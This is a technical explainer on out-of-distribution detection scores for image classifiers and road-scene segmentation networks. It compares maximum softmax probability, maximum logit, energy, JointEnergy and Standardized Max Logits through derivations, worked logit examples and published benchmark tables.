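Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, argue that any score based on a single label wastes information. A photograph with several recognisable objects is more likely to be ID than one with a single strong output. Their score, JointEnergy, adds up a contribution from every label:

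S_joint(x) = log[1 + exp(z_1)] + … + log[1 + exp(z_K)]

A large positive logit adds roughly its own value to the score, while a strongly negative one adds almost nothing. The photograph of the dog and person above scores 8.1, and an OOD photograph with logits of −3, −3 and 5 scores 5.1, although its maximum logit is higher.

Wang and colleagues tested a DenseNet on PASCAL VOC, COCO and NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with 81 labels. Here, in-distribution images are the positive class for FPR95.

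| ID dataset | Maximum logit, AUROC | JointEnergy, AUROC | Maximum logit, FPR95 | JointEnergy, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 89.1% | 92.7% | 43.5% | 33.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 89.2% | 91.1% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| NUS-WIDE | 83.6% | 88.3% | 56.5% | 49.0% |

ODIN's AUROC and FPR95 were identical to the maximum logit's on all three datasets, which is expected if ODIN ranks images by their largest sigmoid probability and its input perturbation has no effect. Summing the raw logits did much worse, with an AUROC of 61.8% on COCO. Most labels are absent from any photograph, so their negative logits outweigh the few positive ones.

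JointEnergy still performs reasonably well. *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning* (2025) compares several scores on the same three datasets, and JointEnergy ranks second, slightly behind the paper's own method. Both scores add up contributions from all labels.

### Scoring each pixel

A self-driving car needs to know where an unfamiliar object is as well as whether the scene contains one. A segmentation network assigns a class such as road, car or building to every pixel, so it outputs K logits per pixel. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the maximum logit to each pixel independently:

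S(i, j) = max_k z_k(i, j)

The result is a map in which low values mark possible OOD objects. The Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation benchmark, built to test this method, consists of two datasets of driving scenes. Earlier researchers pasted objects into photographs, but the lighting and orientation of such objects can reveal that they were added.

StreetHazards avoids this by placing 3D models in a driving simulator, which renders them with correct lighting. It has 5,125 training images with 12 classes and 1,500 test images containing objects from 250 models, including kangaroos, pirate ships and bathtubs. The training and test images show different simulated towns. BDD-Anomaly uses real driving photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues chose motorcycles, trains and bicycles as the OOD classes and removed every image containing them from the training set, leaving 6,280 images for training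 and 810 for testing.

All the scores except the autoencoder's come from one type of segmentation network. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the image, and large errors count as signs of an OOD object. The dropout score measures how much the segmentation network's predictions vary over several runs with random units switched off. The background score uses the probability of a catch-all class. FPR95 is computed with OOD pixels as the positive class.

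| Score | StreetHazards, AUROC | StreetHazards, FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly, AUROC | BDD-Anomaly, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.7% | 33.7% | 87.7% | 24.5% |
| Maximum logit | 89.3% | 26.5% | 92.6% | 14.0% |
| Dropout | 69.9% | 79.4% | 90.8% | 16.6% |
| Background | 58.6% | 69.0% | 69.7% | 40.1% |
| Autoencoder | 66.1% | 91.7% | 64.0% | 74.1% |

The maximum logit did best on both datasets, but its FPR95 of 14.0% on BDD-Anomaly still means many false alarms. OOD objects cover an average of 0.83% of the 921,600 pixels in a BDD-Anomaly image. Catching 95% of those OOD pixels, or about 7,300, would also flag roughly 128,000 ordinary ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged pixels that are OOD, was only 5.4% for the maximum logit and 3.7% for MSP.

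Hendrycks and colleagues found that with both scores, many false alarms fall on the boundaries between objects, though the problem was less severe with the maximum logit. They suggest this happens because the prediction changes from one class to another there. Where a road meets a pavement, the logits for both classes might be 8, so softmax confidence drops to about 50% while the maximum logit stays at 8. Basart adds in a dissertation that the network produces a coarse map and then enlarges it by interpolation, which blurs boundaries less when the scores cover a wider range. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Basart tested them separately.

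### Standardized Max Logits

*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that a segmentation network's maximum logits had different ranges for different predicted classes. A single threshold for every pixel is therefore stricter for some classes than for others. For example, an unexpected object labelled as road could score higher than a correctly labelled train.

Their correction compares each pixel with training pixels that received the same label. If c is the predicted class, the new score is

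S_SML = (max_k z_k − μ_c) / σ_c

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the maximum logit over all training pixels that the network labels as c. Suppose road pixels average 12 and train pixels average 6, both with a standard deviation of 2. A dog that the network labels as road with a logit of 8 scores −2, while a real train with a logit of 7 scores 0.5. The plain maximum logit would have ranked the dog as more familiar.

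The method requires a pass through the training images to compute these statistics, but it doesn't change the network's weights or use OOD images. Jung and colleagues tested it on the validation set of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, 100 photographs of real obstacles on roads. Standardization alone reduced FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5% and raised AUROC from 92.0% to 96.5%. Average precision, another name for a summary of the precision-recall curve, rose from 18.8% to 27.6%. (Hendrycks and colleagues list 18.8% as the FPR95 and 38.1% as the area under the precision-recall curve for the maximum logit on this dataset, apparently having swapped the two.)

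Jung and colleagues then replaced scores near class boundaries with the average of nearby scores away from the boundary, and smoothed the whole map. These two steps raised average precision to 36.6% and reduced FPR95 to 14.5%. The same steps made the plain maximum logit worse, increasing its FPR95 by 2.6 points. Averaging neighbouring scores makes little sense when the pixels have different predicted classes and their logits are on different scales.

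The improvement also helps the car label ordinary road scenes, because every false alarm overwrites a correct label. Jung and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, then measured mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, on normal city scenes. The score fell from 80.3% without a detector to 26.2% with the maximum logit and 68.7% with their full method. Standardization added less than a millisecond to a processing time of about 61 milliseconds per image, and the full method added about 14 milliseconds.

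Results were weaker on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 varied web photographs. The full method had an FPR95 of 49.7% there, compared with 64.9% for the maximum logit. Jung and colleagues also warn that smoothing can erase very small obstacles.

### Road-scene detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors trained for the task now perform much better than Standardized Max Logits on the main road benchmarks. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, *OoDDINO* (2025) lists an average precision of 70.6% for RPL, a 2023 method that requires extra training, and 22.7% for Standardized Max Logits. RPL's figure is also almost twice the 36.6% that Jung and colleagues reported for Standardized Max Logits, their own method, on the validation set. *OoDDINO* lists MSP at 40.3%, well above Standardized Max Logits, whereas Jung and colleagues found MSP far behind. The results may come from different networks, so they are weak evidence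 about which of the two simple scores is better.

Many newer methods use outlier exposure, which trains the network on examples of OOD objects. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) describes four that fine-tune a network on synthetic anomalies. One of them, AEM, still uses the maximum logit as its score after this training, so the two can be combined. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups methods by whether they retrain the segmentation network, use outlier exposure or train an extra network. The maximum logit requires none of these, which is the main reason to keep using it as a baseline.

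Other researchers use language to try to reduce false positives. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) uses text to lower the anomaly scores of ordinary regions, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) uses a vision-language model.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) avoids training on road classes by prompting a general-purpose segmentation model to find the road and taking its single logit for each pixel. A sigmoid turns this logit into an anomaly score close to 0 for confident road pixels and close to 1 for everything else. Because road is the only class, its logit is always the largest, so the score ranks pixels exactly as the maximum logit would. The raw scores also flag manhole covers and the bonnet of the car carrying the camera, so the method adds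 geometric filtering and depth estimates.

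## How the two scores are related mathematically

The softmax score and the maximum logit start from the same K logits, so they can only disagree because of what each formula leaves out. To see what that is, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_max / T), where z_max is the largest logit:

S_T(x) = 1 / Σ_j exp(−(z_max − z_j) / T)

The sum runs over all K classes. The predicted class contributes exp(0) = 1, and every other class contributes a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as its logit falls further below z_max. Because the formula contains only the gaps z_max − z_j, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax score. It does change the maximum logit, which depends on the level of the logits and not on the gaps between them.

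### Adding a constant to every logit

Suppose one image has logits of 6, 3 and 1 and another has 9, 6 and 4. In both cases the largest logit exceeds the others by 3 and 5, so the two images have the same maximum softmax probability at every temperature (94.6% at T = 1). The maximum logit is 6 for the first image and 9 for the second, so that score does distinguish them.

Adding a constant c to all the logits of an image raises its maximum logit by c but doesn't change its softmax score. This affects how images rank by maximum logit only if c varies from image to image.

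Jiachen Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that softmax loses useful information in this way. (Shiyu Liang, who introduced ODIN, is a different researcher.) Their example is a pair of three-class images with logits of about (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), both of which get an MSP of 70%. They propose LogitGap, which in its basic form is the average gap between the largest logit and the others. But LogitGap gives these two images 1.540 and 1.543, so it barely separates them either. Like MSP, it depends only on the gaps between logits, and the two images differ mostly in the overall level of their logits.

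### High temperatures

When T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential in the sum is close to 1 − g/T + g²/(2T²), where g is the gap. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ODIN, uses this expansion to explain why a high temperature helps. It defines two averages over the K − 1 classes that the network didn't predict:

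U1 = the mean of the gaps
U2 = the mean of the squared gaps

The score is then approximately

S_T ≈ 1 / [K − (K − 1) U1 / T + (K − 1) U2 / (2T²)]

A larger U1 raises the score and a larger U2 lowers it. The U2 term has T² in its denominator, so it fades faster as T grows. An exact version of the argument follows from the limit

T (K − 1/S_T) → (K − 1) U1 as T → ∞

At any fixed T, the left side increases with S_T, so it ranks images in the same order as the softmax score. That order must therefore approach the order of U1. Including the predicted class, whose gap is zero, turns U1 into a more familiar quantity:

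(K − 1) U1 / K = z_max − z_mean

At high temperatures, the softmax score ranks images by their largest logit minus their mean logit. For the cat with logits of 6, 4 and −2, the difference is 6 − 2.67 = 3.33. For the airplane with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the difference is 4 − 1.67 = 2.33, so the cat ranks higher, as it did in the earlier table at T = 1000.

The ODIN paper also proves that, without the input perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant that depends on how U1 is distributed among ID and OOD images. This is consistent with the paper's experiments, in which the error levels off.

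U2 helps explain the errors at lower temperatures. It equals the variance of the gaps plus U1², so if two images have the same mean gap, the one whose gaps vary more has the larger U2 and the lower score. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ID images tended to have a larger U2 than OOD images with the same U1, as in the earlier dog photograph example. The U2 term therefore lowers ID scores, and a high temperature removes most of this effect.

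Basic LogitGap is U1, so it gives the high-temperature ranking without requiring a temperature. Liang, Hou and colleagues claim that LogitGap's advantage over the softmax score grows as the temperature rises. The limit above rules this out, because the two rankings converge as T increases and any advantage must eventually vanish.

In practice, the gaps between the largest logit and the others are averaged over only the N largest logits, because the lowest logits add noise when there are many classes. With N = K, the number of classes, this average gives the same ranking as the softmax score at high temperatures. With N = 2, only the gap between the top two logits remains, and the softmax score ranks inputs by this gap at low temperatures.

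### Low temperatures and two-class networks

Let m be the gap between the top two logits. Among the classes the network didn't predict, the runner-up makes the largest contribution to the sum, exp(−m/T), and there are K − 1 such classes. This gives two bounds:

exp(−m/T) ≤ 1/S_T − 1 ≤ (K − 1) exp(−m/T)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −T gives

m − T log(K − 1) ≤ −T log(1/S_T − 1) ≤ m

The middle expression increases with S_T, so it ranks images in the same order as the softmax score. As T approaches 0, the lower bound rises to m, and the images are ranked by the gap between the two largest logits. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) call this gap the logits margin and trace its use for rejecting uncertain predictions back to 1990.

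With few classes, T = 1 is already fairly low. In a four-class network, an image with a margin of 1 has an MSP between 47.5% and 73.1%, and an image with a margin of 5 has one between 98.0% and 99.3%. These ranges don't overlap, so the image with the larger margin always ranks higher. With 1,000 classes, the image with a margin of 5 could have an MSP as low as 12.9%, because the small contributions of the other 999 classes can add up. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) applies similar bounds to calibration. The largest logit alone doesn't determine the temperature needed for a given confidence, but the margin narrows it to a finite range if that confidence is above 50%.

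With only two classes, the maximum softmax probability at temperature T is 1 / [1 + exp(−m/T)], where m is the larger logit minus the smaller. This increases with m at every T, so temperature can't change the ranking of inputs. The maximum logit can still give a different ranking. It is higher for logits of 9 and 8 than for logits of 5 and 1, whereas the softmax score is higher for the second pair at every temperature. If the two logits always summed to zero, the larger one would be m/2 and both scores would give the same ranking.

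With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reverse the order of two images only if one has larger gaps below its top logit at some ranks and smaller gaps at others. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 the scores are 57.6% and 51.2%, but at T = 3 they are 41.1% and 42.8%. According to the paper, though, temperature should matter for only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures.

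That conclusion is too strong for OOD detection. Two images change order if their scores cross anywhere between T = 1 and the chosen temperature, which is much more likely than a crossing at one particular value. The large gains from temperature alone in the ODIN experiments required many changes of order. The paper's conclusion is more plausible for its own task, rejecting likely misclassifications with a calibrated temperature, because that temperature is low and fewer crossings lie between it and 1.

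### Why the mean logit often matters little

At high temperature, the temperature-scaled score ranks images by z_max − z_mean, while the maximum logit score ranks them by z_max. The two rankings would be identical if the mean logit were the same for every image. Ordinary training makes the mean logit fairly constant across images.

Averaging the last layer's formula over the classes gives

z_mean = w_mean · h + b_mean

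where w_mean is the average of the K weight vectors and b_mean is the average of the K constants. The constant part is the same for every image, so it has no effect on the ranking. What matters is whether w_mean is close to zero.

The training loss for an image with correct label y is −log p_y. Its derivative with respect to logit z_k is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. The probabilities sum to one, so the derivatives sum to zero. For the cat photograph with logits of 6, 3 and 1, the derivatives are −0.0535, 0.0471 and 0.0064. The gradient for each weight vector is the corresponding derivative times h, so these gradients also sum to zero. A gradient descent step therefore changes individual weight vectors but not their sum.

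Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this from shift invariance. Adding the same number to one feature's weight in every class shifts all the logits equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. They show that the finite steps of real training can break conservation laws of this general kind. But plain gradient descent conserves this particular sum at any step size, because the numbers it subtracts at each step total zero.

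Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so it also shrinks the sum, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ each time, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Weight decay alone can be slow. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used to train one network, the sum would still have 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate without momentum. But the sum usually starts small, because initial weights are random with a mean of zero. In a network with 1,000 classes, the average of the initial weight vectors is about 1/32 the size of a typical one.

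Adaptive optimisers make the argument approximate. Adam, a common one, rescales the gradient of each weight separately. If one feature's weights in three classes have gradients of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, plain gradient descent preserves the sum of the weights. Adam's first step moves all three weights by about the same distance, one up and two down, so the sum changes. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) discusses the general case, in which a learning rule can break a symmetry of the loss. Weight decay still pulls the sum towards zero, but each new step can change it again. The argument also depends on softmax training. If a multi-label classifier is trained with separate sigmoids, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits need not sum to zero.

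Measurements from Liang, Hou and colleagues suggest how large the remaining error is. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 9.0 on ID images and between 5.5 and 7.7 on four OOD datasets. Their figures imply that the mean of all ten logits was 0.8 for ID images and 1.1 to 1.3 for OOD images. The mean therefore differs between ID and OOD images by about 0.5 at most, while the largest logit differs by up to 3.5.

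Explicitly subtracting the mean logit avoids relying on the training procedure. Cattelan and Silva subtract the mean, divide the logits by a measure of their overall size, and use the largest result as a confidence score. Adding a constant to every logit therefore doesn't change the score. They report considerable gains for many of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested, although their task was to detect misclassified images.

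### The energy score

SCALE and Logit Scaling both finish by computing the energy score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for MSP. With a temperature, it is

S_energy(x) = T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" defines energy with a minus sign, a convention borrowed from physics, so familiar images have low energy and a high score. The paper recommends T = 1, which leaves no parameter to tune.

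At T = 1, the sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of softmax. Taking the logarithm of MSP = exp(z_max) / Σ_k exp(z_k) therefore gives log MSP = z_max − S_energy, or

S_energy = z_max − log MSP

MSP is at most 1 and at least 1/K, so −log MSP lies between 0 and log K. This gives the bound

z_max ≤ S_energy ≤ z_max + log K

The energy score can exceed the maximum logit by at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The difference reaches this limit only if all the logits are equal, and it is close to zero when the network is confident.

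The identity also shows that the energy score adds a small amount to each image's maximum logit, and that this amount is larger when the image's MSP is lower. The energy score is therefore not a compromise between the maximum logit and MSP.

Liu and colleagues use the identity to criticise MSP. The logarithm of MSP is z_max minus S_energy, and both terms tend to be higher for ID images, so the subtraction removes much of the signal. They compare a CIFAR-10 image with one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. MSP is 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, but the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Because both MSP values are so close to 1, the maximum logits must be almost identical to the energy scores, so this example supports either as a replacement for MSP.

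"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" reports results for a Wide ResNet on six OOD datasets. With ID as the positive class, average FPR95 fell from 51.0% for MSP to 33.0% for the energy score on CIFAR-10, and from 80.4% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100. Average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 79.6% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as ID, however, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2% on images of textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on SVHN. ODIN's average FPR95 was close to the energy score's, at 35.7% on CIFAR-10 and 74.6% on CIFAR-100. One would expect this if a high temperature approximates the maximum logit, though ODIN also alters the images.

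Liu and colleagues leave the maximum logit out of their main comparisons. Liang, Hou and colleagues compared it with the energy score on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and found an average AUROC of 89.9% for the maximum logit and 90.0% for the energy score.

Liu and colleagues also claim that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the training data, meaning that it is higher where training images are more common. The training loss alone can't ensure this, because it is shift invariant. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits, with a different constant for each image, would leave the loss unchanged but could change the energy scores arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues reply in effect that training raises the correct logit and so tends to raise the energy score of training images. That is a reasonable account of training, but it doesn't show that the final scores match a density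 or that OOD images score low.

### Temperature in the energy score

With a temperature T, the upper bound on the energy score becomes z_max + T log K. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) give this bound in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* and describe the energy score as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit. As T approaches 0, the upper and lower bounds converge, so the energy score approaches the maximum logit.

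At high temperatures, the energy score behaves differently. The same kind of expansion as before gives

S_energy ≈ T log K + z_mean

The term T log K is the same for every image, so the score tends to rank images by their mean logit. The limits for the two formulas are therefore:

| Score | T close to 0 | T = 1 | Very large T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Gap between the top two logits | MSP | Largest logit minus mean logit |
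| Energy score | Largest logit | Standard energy score | Mean logit |

Liu and colleagues found that raising T from 1 towards 1000 made the energy score worse at separating ID from OOD images, which they attribute to more uniform predictions. The limit suggests a more specific reason, which is that training leaves little useful information in the mean logit. In the ResNet-50 measurements above, the mean was slightly higher for OOD images, so ranking by it would tend to place them above ID images. A high temperature can therefore help the softmax score and harm the energy score on the same network.

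### Two worked pairs

In an invented example of how the scores can disagree, a four-class network gives an ID image logits of (12, 11, 0, −3) and an OOD image logits of (6, 1, 1, 0). The ID image strongly matches two similar classes, while the OOD image weakly matches one.

| Score | ID image | OOD image | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 (MSP) | 73.1% | 98.4% | OOD |
| Softmax, T = 4 | 54.0% | 55.7% | OOD |
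| Softmax, T = 5 | 51.0% | 49.1% | ID |
| Softmax, T = 1000 | 25.18% | 25.10% | ID |
| Maximum logit | 12 | 6 | ID |
| Energy score, T = 1 | 12.31 | 6.02 | ID |

MSP gets the order wrong at T = 1 because the gap between the top two logits is only 1 for the ID image and 5 for the OOD image. The other gaps are much larger for the ID image (12 and 15, against 5 and 6), but they hardly affect the score at this temperature. Raising the temperature gives them more influence, and the order becomes correct above about T = 4.4. A calibrated temperature of 2 would therefore not correct it.

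ODIN's expansion is inaccurate for this pair at low temperatures. U1 is 9.3 for the ID image and 5.3 for the OOD image, and U2 is 123.3 and 28.7, respectively. With only these two terms, the predicted order of the images changes at about T = 11.8, well above the true value, because the gaps of 12 and 15 are too large for the approximation at such low temperatures. At T = 1000 the approximation is accurate, and the ID image scores higher because its largest logit exceeds its mean logit by 7, compared with 4 for the OOD image.

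The maximum logit can also be the score that fails, for example, when the OOD image has logits of (9, 8.8, 1, 0) and the ID image has logits of (7, 0, −1, −2).

| Score | ID image | OOD image | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 (MSP) | 99.9% | 55.0% | ID |
| Softmax, T = 4 | 70.7% | 45.6% | ID |
| Softmax, T = 5 | 62.0% | 43.0% | ID |
| Softmax, T = 1000 | 25.15% | 25.11% | ID |
| Maximum logit | 7 | 9 | OOD |
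| Energy score, T = 1 | 7.00 | 9.60 | OOD |

The OOD image activates two classes almost equally, which lowers its MSP but doesn't affect its maximum logit of 9. The OOD image's lead grows from 2 under the maximum logit to 2.6 under the energy score, because a lower MSP raises the energy score for a given maximum logit. MSP ranks the ID image above the OOD image at every temperature, since the gaps between the ID image's top logit and its other logits (7, 8 and 9) are at least as large as the OOD image's (0.2, 8 and 9).

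High temperature and the maximum logit disagree here because the mean logit is 4.7 for the OOD image and only 1 for the ID image. A network whose weight vectors sum to zero couldn't produce this pair, because its mean logit would be the same for both images. It could still produce a similar failure with more classes. With ten classes, for example, the OOD image could have logits of 9 and 8.8 and eight of about −2.2, while the ID image has one logit of 7 and nine of about −0.8, so that both means are zero. MSP still ranks the ID image higher, at 99.6% against 55%, but a very high temperature now ranks the OOD image higher, as the maximum logit does.

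## Results on near and far out-of-distribution data

MSP and the maximum logit each fail on some invented logits, so choosing between them depends on how often each fails on real images. In the broadest comparison, OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran 20 post-hoc detectors and reported near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. The maximum logit's advantage over MSP is largest on far-OOD data, and it sometimes does worse than MSP on near-OOD data.

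### Drawing the line between near and far

For the two CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues group OOD images by content. The near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show specific objects such as bottles and apples. For CIFAR-100, they are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Both CIFAR datasets come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so their photographs differ in class but hardly in style. The far-OOD datasets are handwritten digits from MNIST, house numbers from SVHN, textures, and scenes from Places365.

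Because ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied classes, it is hard to say which OOD datasets are close to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at how well detectors performed on each OOD dataset and put the hardest datasets in the near group. They used the same groups for ImageNet-200.

- SSB-hard (near): 49,000 photographs from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains the ImageNet-1K classes.
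- NINCO (near): 5,879 photographs that researchers selected by hand.
- iNaturalist (far): photographs of plants.
- Textures (far): images of surfaces and patterns.
- OpenImage-O (far): varied photographs from Open Images, a general-purpose collection.

Saying that near-OOD images are harder to detect on ImageNet-1K is therefore partly circular, because they were put in the near group for being hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues list the greater difficulty of near-OOD data among their findings, but for ImageNet-1K this finding can't show that the images are harder to detect because they resemble the training classes. SSB-hard can also be considered near because it comes from the same source as the ID images. The circularity matters less when comparing two scores within one group, because both are tested on the same images.

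NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced it, found that older OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K contained many photographs of ID objects. Suppose a photograph labelled as an unfamiliar flower also shows a dog of a known breed. A detector that gives it a high score has correctly responded to the dog, but the benchmark counts an error. This penalises good detectors and can distort a comparison if one score responds more strongly than another to the known object. The CIFAR tests had a similar problem, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 whose content overlapped with the ID classes.

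They also left out the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN from the original ODIN experiments, because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial. Each group result is an unweighted average over its datasets, so a NINCO photograph counts for about eight times as much as one from SSB-hard.

### AUROC for five scores

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of the three smaller ID datasets and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a single pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

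| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Calibrated temperature | 88.09 / 90.97 | 80.90 / 78.74 | 83.69 / 90.82 | 77.14 / 87.56 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / – | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Energy score | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
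| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |

The maximum logit's largest gain over MSP is on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, where AUROC rises by 4.3 points. MSP puts 14.8% of the pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order, and the maximum logit reduces this share to 10.4%, a drop of almost 30%. On near-OOD data for the same network, this share falls only from 24.0% to 23.5%.

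On near-OOD data, the maximum logit scores 0.5 points below MSP for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points below it for ImageNet-200. The CIFAR-10 difference is about as large as the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.25 points for MSP and 0.47 for the maximum logit), so it could be chance. The ImageNet-200 difference is less likely to be chance because the standard deviations were only 0.06 and 0.04.

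Calibrated temperature always scores higher than MSP, by 0.06 to 2.3 points. It also beats the maximum logit on near-OOD data for every ID dataset except CIFAR-100, where it trails by 0.15 points. The maximum logit beats calibrated temperature on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. Averaged over the four ID datasets, near-OOD AUROC is 81.9% for MSP, 82.0% for the maximum logit and 82.5% for calibrated temperature. Someone who expects mostly near-OOD images therefore has little reason to switch from MSP to the maximum logit, and slightly more reason to fit a temperature.

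The energy score is within 0.6 points of the maximum logit wherever the table reports both, as expected from their formulas. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, the energy score reaches 79.77%, which is 2.0 points above MSP, and the maximum logit would probably score about the same.

By that estimate, the gain over MSP on far-OOD data is about 0.4 points with 10 classes, 2 with 100, 1 with 200 and 4.3 with 1,000. This agrees only loosely with Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that the maximum logit helps more when there are many classes. On near-OOD data, the corresponding changes are −0.5, 0.8, −0.4 and 0.4 points, with no trend. The networks also differ in their training images and, for ImageNet-1K, in architecture, so the table can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

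For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD and far-OOD groups were based only on image content, so comparing them tests whether near-OOD data is harder to detect. The four scores with results for both groups all did slightly better on the near-OOD images. MSP's AUROC was 80.27% on near-OOD images and 77.76% on far-OOD images. RMDS, which uses distances between feature vectors, did better on far-OOD images, as expected, with 82.92% compared with 80.15% on near-OOD images. An OOD image can therefore look plainly different from the training classes to a person and still be hard to detect from the logits.

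ODIN's results are much weaker than those in its 2017 paper. It scores below MSP on near-OOD data for all four ID datasets, and also on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues chose its settings on separate validation images instead of images from the test datasets, and they used a different network and cleaner OOD data. Without its change to the image, ODIN at a high temperature should rank images much as the maximum logit does, but it scores 4.7 points lower than the maximum logit on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. If Zhang and colleagues chose a high temperature, the change to the image probably caused most of that loss.

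### Compared with stronger detectors

Other post-hoc detectors use more of the network than its logits. KNN measures the distance from an image's feature vector to those of nearby training images. ViM adds to the energy score a penalty for the part of the feature vector that lies outside the directions in which training features mostly vary. ReAct caps unusually large activations, while ASH sets most activations to zero and adjusts the rest before the last layer computes the logits. Zhang and colleagues report these near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs, in per cent:

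| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

On far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, ASH beats the maximum logit by 6.2 points, a larger margin than the maximum logit has over MSP. Seven post-hoc detectors do better than the maximum logit there. The maximum logit is therefore a good replacement for MSP on such data, but far from the best score available for a ResNet-50.

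On near-OOD data, the simple scores come much closer to the detectors that use more information from the network. On ImageNet-1K, ASH leads calibrated temperature by only 1.0 point and ReAct leads it by 0.2, while KNN and ViM both score below MSP. On ImageNet-200, calibrated temperature has the highest near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc detector that Zhang and colleagues tested, with MSP second.

ASH's results also show the risk of choosing a detector from one benchmark. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its AUROC is more than 12 points below MSP's in both the near- and far-OOD groups. KNN has the best near-OOD result in this table for CIFAR-10 but the worst for ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method wins consistently. MSP and the maximum logit are rarely the best, but neither does as badly as ASH does on CIFAR-10.

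The same results include Hendrycks and colleagues' method of comparing softmax probabilities with a template for each class. On ImageNet-1K, it is 0.2 points better than the maximum logit on near-OOD data and 2.0 points worse on far-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, it is more than 8 points worse on both, which supports their decision to recommend the simpler maximum logit.

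Zhang and colleagues also timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images. MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added little to the classifier's own running time. They name ASH and KNN among the methods that can be orders of magnitude slower.

### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide how a detector performs at the threshold used in practice. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports both AUROC and FPR95 for MSP on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. FPR95 here is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

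| OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 84.3% | 99.2% |
| Uniform noise | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Cropped TinyImageNet | 82.0% | 66.6% |
| Resized TinyImageNet | 72.2% | 79.2% |

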